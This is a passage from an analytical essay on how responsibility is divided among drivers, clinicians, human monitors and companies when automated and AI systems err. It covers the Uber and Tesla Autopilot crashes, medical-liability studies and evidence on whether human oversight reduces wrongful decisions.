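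Only Vasquez, the backup driver, faced criminal charges. An Arizona county prosecutor found no basis in March 2019 for charging Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

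If only criminal blame counted, Vasquez's share would be about 50 percentage points too high. That puts her in a moral crumple zone, but it doesn't make her a scapegoat, because she could have prevented the death and chose to do something else. Uber did pay the family, and the NTSB criticised the company at length in its report. But the NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's failures only as contributing factors, although its evidence suggests that either Vasquez or Uber could have prevented the crash.

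### Dividing the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the blame for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

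In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. He had already settled with the victims and wasn't a defendant, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict, before any reduction for McGee's share, at $329 million. Subtracting Angulo's $70 million and the $200 million in punitive damages leaves about $59 million for Benavides's side. Tesla owes a third of the two losses, or, in millions of dollars,

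$$0.33\times(59+70)\approx 42.6$$

This matches the $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo that Insurance Journal reports. Punitive damages bring the total to about $243 million. They are meant to punish Tesla's conduct, so the jury's fault percentages don't reduce them.

Tesla's liability for damages depended heavily on the victims being bystanders. If McGee had been injured and had sued Tesla, he would have recovered nothing in most states with the same split of fault, because he was mostly to blame, according to Marquette University Law School. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. A manufacturer can therefore deserve a third of the blame for a driver's death and owe no damages.

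### A driver who had agreed to watch

The best argument for Tesla is that McGee had a duty to watch the road and could have stopped the car. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) pointed out that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that he admitted he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla had warned drivers about Autopilot's limits, though McGee hadn't read the warnings. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that the missing features had risks of their own. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for threats that aren't there and get hit from behind.

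The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have expected drivers like McGee and designed for them, so they didn't need to show that he was careful. According to Fortune (2025), they said Autopilot should have worked only on the large roads it was built for, and that it had detected the Tahoe but hadn't warned McGee. They also said Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Michigan Public (2025) reported that their lead lawyer told the jury the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people.

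Two other companies' systems weaken Tesla's claim about other cars. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Uber's test cars also would not drive themselves outside mapped routes. Location limits and better driver monitoring were therefore feasible in 2019, even if they weren't standard. The demand for automatic braking is less persuasive, since it would require the car to override a driver whose foot is on the accelerator.

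It is harder to say whether those features would have saved Benavides. If Autopilot had refused to run on that road, McGee would have been steering and might not have reached for his phone, or he might have reached for it anyway, as drivers in ordinary cars do. Suppose he would certainly have prevented the crash by paying attention, and Tesla had a 50% chance of preventing it by designing the car differently. The control-against-blame test then gives McGee 1/1.5 of the blame (67%) and Tesla 0.5/1.5 (33%). The jurors didn't use this formula, but their split is reasonable for people who thought Tesla's choices might well have mattered. It is also far from even, unlike the ratings Awad and Levine got from a national sample when driver and car both erred.

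The punitive damages are harder to defend. Florida law reserves them for conduct close to manslaughter, and in 2025 a state appeal court rejected them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that they should also be unavailable when someone else was mainly at fault. That doesn't follow morally, because McGee's recklessness doesn't make Tesla's conduct any better. But the foundation's other argument, that Tesla followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings, is relevant to whether Tesla was reckless.

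In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share, according to Electrek. That limit would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, so the division of blame could still change.

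Few other juries have had the chance to make such a division, because Tesla usually settles Autopilot cases before trial. In September 2026, for example, it settled a case about a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential.

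### A rule made before the crash

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle part of the question in advance. Under the Act, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely without a person monitoring it and standing ready to intervene. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge is still responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

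Each authorised system must have a company responsible for keeping it safe and legal, and that company can be fined or lose the authorisation if it fails to do so. Hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. But the company doesn't automatically become guilty of the offence a human driver would have committed, so a fatal mistake by the car may end in a regulatory penalty with nobody convicted of causing the death. Victims' compensation doesn't depend on a conviction, because an earlier law, from 2018, makes the car's insurer pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

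The Act wouldn't have protected McGee, since Autopilot required him to watch, or Vasquez, whose job was to monitor a test car. But it stops a company from advertising a car that drives itself and then blaming the owner for believing it. It also lets ministers restrict the words companies use to market driver assistance, which addresses the complaint about Autopilot's name.

Handing control back to the driver remains a problem. A self-driving car may issue a "transition demand", which gives the driver a set period to take over. Her immunity generally ends when that period does. The Act doesn't set one period for all cars. If regulators allowed three seconds because that is roughly the average takeover time in experiments, many drivers would become answerable for the car before they understood what it was doing. Regulators would do better to plan for the slowest drivers and require the car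 to stop safely if nobody responds.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but its main provisions take effect only when ministers bring them into force. The Department for Transport said in June 2025 that it expected full implementation in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, British drivers in December 2026 can't yet rely on the immunity and are still responsible for how their cars drive.

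### Monitors without a steering wheel

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to shield or blame, though people may still be watching it. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, employs remote workers to help cars in confusing situations, such as when a lane is blocked. In *Fleet response* (2024), the company says that a worker can answer the car's question or suggest a path, but the software keeps control of the car and can reject the suggestion.

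Such a worker could hardly have saved Herzberg, because the car would have had to recognise that it needed help, send the question and get an answer within a few seconds. But the worker can be at fault for a bad answer. Suppose a taxi stops behind a school bus and asks whether the bus's red lights are flashing. If she carelessly says no when they are clearly visible, she deserves part of the blame. If the video was blurred or she had ten other cars waiting, more of the blame belongs to the company that set up the work that way.

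When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. She could make the car stop but had no steering wheel or pedals in front of her. She could reasonably answer for ignoring an obvious hazard when stopping would have helped, but not for failing to swerve. In January 2026, Tesla began running some cars without a monitor.

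In the United States, liability for these cars depends largely on state law and the facts of each crash. The company is usually the obvious party to sue, because it chose the software, the route and the number of cars per worker. Traffic law has been slower to adapt, since a police officer who stops an empty car has no driver to ticket. Under a California law whose main provisions apply from July 2026, the officer can instead issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which isn't an ordinary fine. The notice goes to the company, which can change how the whole fleet drives, rather than to the remote worker on shift.

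## Who answers when a clinician follows or rejects an AI's advice?

A doctor usually has more time to consider an AI system's advice than a driver has to take back control of a self-driving car, and she can also examine the patient herself. This gives her more control than most people who monitor automated systems have. But the software may have learned from more cases than she will ever see, so it isn't obvious when a careful doctor should defer to it.

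In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied this rule to AI advice. Because the law protects doctors who give standard care, a doctor who gives an unusual treatment on an AI's advice may be liable if it injures the patient. Her likely exposure in each case is as follows:

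| What the doctor does | Result for the patient | Exposure if the AI recommended standard care | Exposure if it recommended something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | No injury | None | None |
| Follows wrong advice | Injury | Low, because she gave standard care | High, because she departed from it |
| Rejects right advice | Injury | High, because she departed from standard care | Low for now, because she gave it |
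| Rejects wrong advice | No injury | None | None |

A doctor who follows an AI's advice without checking it is equally careless whether the advice is right or wrong, but can face a legal claim only if it is wrong.

Under this rule, doctors are legally safest when they use AI only to confirm the usual treatment, so its advice goes unused when another treatment would work better. Price and colleagues expected the rule to change as AI becomes part of standard care. Doctors could then defend themselves by showing that they followed the AI, and might eventually be liable for rejecting advice that was unusual but correct, as MedTech Dive reported at the time.

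Diagnosis fits the table less well because there is no standard answer to whether a scan shows a bleed. A doctor who accepts a wrong all-clear may be liable if a competent doctor would have seen the bleed. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes a 2023 case, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, in which doctors followed heart-screening software that had wrongly classified a young adult as normal. The patient had a family history of congenital heart defects and died weeks later. The court let the case go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the result or reached the right one themselves.

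Such judgments are rare. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions that dealt with physical injuries from software, some of them outside medicine. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Most evidence on how juries would treat these cases therefore comes from experiments.

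### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,000 Americans to read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. Her doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

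Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German members of the public (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Higher ratings mean less blame.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
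| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| High dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| High dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In 2020, participants judged the doctor who accepted the high dose slightly more favourably than the one who rejected it. If jurors simply followed the standard of care, she would have come off much worse. Participants seem to have counted both providing standard treatment and following the AI's recommendation in a doctor's favour, so a doctor was safest when the AI recommended standard treatment and she provided it.

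The penalty for rejecting the AI's advice was much smaller in the later American sample. It fell from 1.9 points to 0.7 when the AI had recommended standard care, and it almost disappeared when the AI had recommended the high dose. Public opinion may have changed, but the samples may also differ. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American participants. The 2020 results held up when Tobia and colleagues included the people they had excluded.

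German courts usually rely on experts they appoint themselves, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors. The doctors were more lenient than the public but drew a similar distinction. When the AI recommended the standard dose, they rated the doctor 6.03 for accepting the advice and 5.31 for rejecting it. When it recommended the high dose, they judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. A panel of doctors might therefore also penalise a colleague for overruling an AI that recommended standard care.

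### What a recorded flag tells a jury

Radiologists' software often leaves a record of what it found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in the journal *NEJM AI*, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how this affects blame. More than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some read a version without AI, and others read one in which an AI system had either found the problem or missed it too.

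In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the story. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. That rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed its flag. It fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed, but that difference could be due to chance.

A recorded flag can make the bleed seem more obvious to a jury than it may have been to a human eye, because it shows that something in the image was detectable. It also shows the jury that the radiologist had a warning, which a colleague working without AI would not have had, so she deserves more blame if she dismissed it carelessly.

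How much a missed bleed should count against a radiologist who dismissed the AI's flag depends on how often the flags are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so a good radiologist has to dismiss about two flags in three. A jury sees only the dismissed flag that turned out to be correct, not the false ones the radiologist was right to dismiss.

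Disagreeing with an AI can be good practice. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven radiologists looked for fractures in children with brittle bones. In 86 instances at least five of them disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. A single radiologist who disagrees would probably be right less often, but a juror who assumes the AI is normally right could still be badly mistaken.

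Telling people about the AI's errors helped the radiologist's case. When Bernstein and colleagues gave participants the AI's false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that are wrong), only a third sided with the patient in the case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as "magic", and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they know that it makes mistakes.

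Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge her. In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag. Of the 142 told that she had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 told that she had also read it beforehand without the AI. Some of this leniency seems warranted because she had taken more care, although she made the same final decision after seeing the same flag.

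These participants answered alone, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors, so the experiments are better evidence of what raises or lowers blame than of how often real patients would win in court.

### Liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that doctors will absorb liability for an AI's errors as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat. This is a legal version of the moral crumple zone. In their example, software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may make her doubt her own assessment. NHS guidance requires a professional to make the final decision, so the choice of treatment is hers even if it does harm.

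English law also makes the doctor the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer must prove a defect in software that few people can interpret. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and her employer has to pay for her negligence, so there will be money to collect. But this liability depends on the doctor being at fault. She may find it hard to recover anything from the developer, whose contract may prevent this. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at an NHS trust, describes himself in the paper's declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink".

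Many clinicians already feel responsible after a patient comes to harm, even when the organisation was at fault, and some become depressed or suicidal. Learning from a mistake can help them recover. Lawton and colleagues worry that this will be harder when nobody can explain why an AI made its recommendation.

One argument for holding doctors responsible is that hospitals train and pay them to exercise judgment, including about when to trust a tool. Many doctors accept this. *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) reports that surgeons in focus groups run by the law professor Sara Gerke generally agreed that final responsibility was theirs. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist considered a case in which a colleague trusts the machine and the patient then dies by suicide, and concluded that "it's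 still the psychiatrist's fault".

The reply is right about errors that a doctor's judgment can catch. She should notice if the software recommends insulin for someone who can't safely inject it, because knowing the patient is her job. But she can't discover from one patient that the model performs badly for an ethnic group. Like the bank's seventy discriminatory refusals, that fault appears only when someone compares many cases, which the developer and the hospital are better placed to do. Doctors also rely on blood tests they couldn't perform themselves, and few people would blame a doctor for a laboratory mistake she couldn't have detected.

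*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters whom the law blames even if the hospital pays, because a lawsuit can still damage a doctor's career and personal life, and a developer who never pays has little reason to improve its product beyond what sells. The second point seems more important because it concerns future patients as well as the doctor.

Lawton and colleagues suggest that the software could display predictions of how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, and leave the doctor and patient to choose. The choice would then be more their own, though a wrong prediction could still mislead them.

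### What the vendor's contract does

According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, vendors of medical AI commonly try to disclaim responsibility for its outputs, particularly if the hospital has customised the model, and to limit their cover to authorised uses. The terms for general chatbots go further. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* reports that under OpenAI's terms, ChatGPT users must not treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and they use it at their "sole risk".

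A contract between a vendor and a hospital mostly determines which of them ultimately pays. A patient who never signed it can ordinarily still sue either one. But in *Sampson*, the court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence left the final decision to doctors. That clause helped protect the developer even though it gave doctors no new way to notice when the software was wrong.

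Developers don't always escape liability in court. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, according to Mello and Guha, a court upheld a claim that a badly designed interface had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. Hospitals can also refuse one-sided contract terms, since many vendors compete for their business. Mello and Guha recommend contracts that make the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for misuse. Digital Diagnostics already accepts liability for injuries arising from its system for detecting diabetic eye disease, and carries malpractice insurance for it.

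### How advice changes doctors' errors

How much blame a doctor deserves for following bad advice depends partly on how hard that advice is to resist. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

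These results show automation bias even in experts. However, the radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions, which may have encouraged them to trust the system, and no patient's health depended on their answers. The results also make it harder to call a doctor incompetent for following a wrong suggestion, since most of her colleagues might do the same.

In other settings, doctors can be more sceptical of a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But the AI also raised more false alarms, so the final decisions were less accurate when the first opinion came from the AI (80.8%) than when it came from a human (85.0%).

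The best evidence about patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with ordinary screening, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

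Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, so the final results, published in January 2026, also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's aim was to check that AI didn't make screening worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose by 6.7 percentage points, with no loss of specificity.

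MASAI shows that patients can do better on average even if wrong AI scores mislead some radiologists. It compared whole screening programmes, so it doesn't measure how often individual radiologists were misled. It also assigned a second reader to the scans the AI scored as highest risk, so that nobody had to dismiss the most serious warnings alone.

Using AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had begun using it to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

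Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate. The study wasn't randomised, and the centres were doing many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it complicates blame, because a doctor would still have a legal duty to do what a competent colleague could do without the AI, even though the hospital's decision to introduce it had made her less able to do so. A hospital that knows of this risk ought to test its doctors' unaided performance.

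### Following advice one thinks is wrong

A radiologist who dismisses a correct AI flag risks a lawsuit, but patients rarely sue if she accepts a false one, so fear of blame gives her a reason to accept flags she thinks are wrong. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-juror studies, as saying that if a radiologist wrongly disagrees with AI, "this will be used against you". When she accepts a false flag, the patient may go through anxious days and the discomfort of unnecessary scans or other tests, and everyone shares the cost.

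In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 20 said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess themselves. The survey didn't measure whether either group changed its reports.

An earlier experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (2023), did measure decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. When the AI raised a false alarm, they recommended an unnecessary scan 80.5% of the time if they believed the AI's result would be deleted, and 86.0% if they believed it would be kept. Without AI, they recommended one for 51.4% of the same images.

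The difference between 80.5% and 86.0% is consistent with defensive behaviour, since only the expected record had changed. But most of the increase came from seeing the AI's answer at all, so hiding the AI's output from juries would probably not restore doctors' independent judgment. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only six radiologists.

Deferring to an AI's all-clear can be worse for the patient than rejecting it. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* describes a hypothetical doctor who suspects an abnormality but withdraws the finding because the AI reports none. If her suspicion was right, she deserves more blame than a colleague who honestly missed the abnormality, because she noticed it and could have ordered another test. Yet if the file contains only the AI's all-clear and her final report, the two cases look the same, and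 a jury may treat hers as a mistake that even the AI made. Recording her first reading before she sees the AI's answer would reveal the difference and give her a reason to stand by what she saw.

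## Does adding a human monitor lower the total number of violations?

Whether a human monitor reduces ethical violations depends partly on whether the team is compared with the AI alone, a person working alone, or two people who check each other. For example, a radiologist who catches a problem the software missed does better than the software would have alone, but one who withdraws a correct finding because the software reports nothing does worse than if she had worked without it.

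The right comparison depends on what an organisation would otherwise do. If the bank's model already refuses applicants automatically, the bank needs to know whether an officer's review would prevent some wrongful refusals. If officers currently decide alone, it needs to know whether a model monitored by an officer would discriminate less than they do. A hospital where two radiologists read every mammogram has to compare the AI and one radiologist with the existing pair, as the MASAI trial did for most of its scans.

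### An illustrative model

Suppose an AI system proposes a violation in a share $p$ of its decisions. A monitor stops a share $d$ of these violations. She also turns a share $i$ of the acceptable outputs into violations, for example by refusing a qualified applicant the model would have accepted. The violation rate with a monitor is then

$$p(1-d)+(1-p)i$$

and she lowers it only if $pd$ is greater than $(1-p)i$.

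A human monitor can go from reducing violations to increasing them as the AI improves, even if her own performance stays the same. For example, suppose she stops 40% of violations but turns 1% of acceptable outputs into violations. If the AI proposes 100 violations in 1,000 decisions, she stops 40 and adds 9, so the rate falls from 10% to 6.9%. If it proposes only 20, she stops 8 and adds about 10, so the rate rises from 2% to 2.2%. She breaks even when the AI's own rate is about 2.4%.

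Measured values of $d$ vary widely. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the students with the robot partner found about two-thirds of the defects it had missed. If each group also spoiled 1% of acceptable outputs, the testers would add more violations than they prevented with any AI whose violation rate was below 6.8%, and the students would do so with any AI below 1.5%. People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so $d$ probably falls as $p$ does, which makes the break-even rate for a good system higher than the formula suggests.

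The other comparisons need a human violation rate, so suppose a loan officer working alone wrongs 8% of applicants. Suppose also that a colleague who reviews her decisions is exactly as good as the monitor above.

| Who decides | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 10% |
| Officer alone | 8% |
| AI with a human monitor | 6.9% |
| Officer with a second officer | 5.7% |

With these invented numbers, a bank would be right to add a monitor to its model or to replace a lone officer with the monitored model, but wrong to replace one of two officers with the model.

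### What to count

To measure $p$, $d$ or $i$, someone must first decide which outputs are violations. This is easy for a misreported die roll but hard for discrimination. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect fundamental rights. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an overseer in hiring would have to apply EU non-discrimination law instead of the developer's statistical measure of fairness, and that this law has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. Two lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a particular override prevented or caused discrimination.

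In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep low scorers out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, estimate that full compliance would have raised the chance of incarceration for young defendants by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual rise was 4 points. Young people get higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Whether the judges made many mistakes or prevented most of the harm depends on whether a violation means departing from the score or imprisoning someone for being young.

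The same freedom also caused harm. Racial disparities did not detectably change across the state, but sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants in the courts that seemed to use the score most. This was partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score. Judges also imprisoned more than half of the people the tool recommended diverting. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The values of $d$ and $i$ for these judges depend on which of these outcomes one counts as wrongs.

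### Child-welfare hotlines

The most encouraging evidence for human monitors comes from American child-welfare agencies, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its hotline staff a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20. The tool labels the riskiest reports "mandatory", though workers can decline to investigate them if a supervisor agrees. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers had noticed the errors.

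Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the screen correctly labelled mandatory and 57% of those it wrongly labelled mandatory. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels, which is a respectable $d$, but they also rejected 34% of the correct ones, so they distinguished only modestly between the two.

The workers did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting the families, the agency opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. These visits matter because the investigators met the families, while the "correct" score is only a prediction.

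Hotline workers had advantages that many monitors lack. They had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after the tool was introduced will do as well.

The county's data also allow a rough comparison between the tool and the workers. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated how often each would have led to an investigation when the workers had a choice.

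| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The racial gap was less than half as large when workers used the tool as it would have been under a simulated rule of following the tool alone, but it was about the same as when workers had no tool. The simulated rule would also have investigated more families in total, but that doesn't explain the whole difference between the rule and the workers, because the rule would have made a Black child 1.36 times as likely as a white child to be investigated, compared with 1.16 times under the workers.

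Accuracy would be a more direct measure of wrongful investigations than the gap in investigations, which may reflect differences in underlying risk. But the accuracy results are fragile. The tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it in the first version of the analysis, but 2 points less accurate after the county supplied corrected data.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in another county, measured harm to children directly. It gave teams of social workers access to a similar score for a random selection of families, covering 4,681 children in all. Children whose cases came with a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams made better choices about which families to investigate, apparently because the score drew their attention to changes in a family's circumstances. They didn't investigate more families,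 or investigate high-scoring families more often.

This is strong evidence that people with an algorithm can protect children better than people without one, but weaker evidence that the people improved on the algorithm. The law ruled out letting the software decide alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated that option under assumptions that favoured it. They write in their abstract that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but the difference in harm to children was not statistically significant. The case for including people rests more on fairness. In the simulation, the algorithm alone would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children much more often, with no sign of reducing harm more.

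The designers had deliberately given the algorithm only the family's history and left the workers to assess the new allegation. A monitor who knows something the algorithm doesn't has a reason to disagree with it. The loan officer who spends forty seconds looking at the same file as the model has much less to contribute.

### Judges, recruiters and their own preferences

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to release people after arrest or require a cash deposit first. In a random selection of hearings, the judge also saw an algorithm's recommendation based on a risk score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. They estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have stayed out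 of trouble without it. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge, though that result concerns models from 2024.

As in Allegheny County, the human improved on the machine, but not the reverse. This result comes from one judge, however, and other people may be worse at the task. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a 2019 online experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who saw an algorithm's predictions about defendants were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the algorithm itself. The predictions also affected judgments of high-risk defendants differently by race. As monitors, those participants would have made the system less accurate and possibly less fair.

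People can also bring their own prejudices to the job. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany choose whom to lend to or hire from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had already done an arithmetic task and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Some professionals decided alone. Others saw ratings from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

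Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI no less than the fair one. Professionals working alone had favoured women and Germans. They favoured men when using the generic AI, while the fair AI removed the preference for women but not the nationality bias. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

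The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from this study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but testing the second requires a comparison with the AI deciding alone, which the experiment didn't include. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI, deciding alone, would have followed its own ratings every time, so the professionals probably reduced its discrimination. In the same way, they would have made the fair AI's decisions less impartial. Overseers who pull every system towards their own preferences therefore improve the decisions of a system more biased than they are, but worsen those of a less biased one.

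### A comparison from 2026

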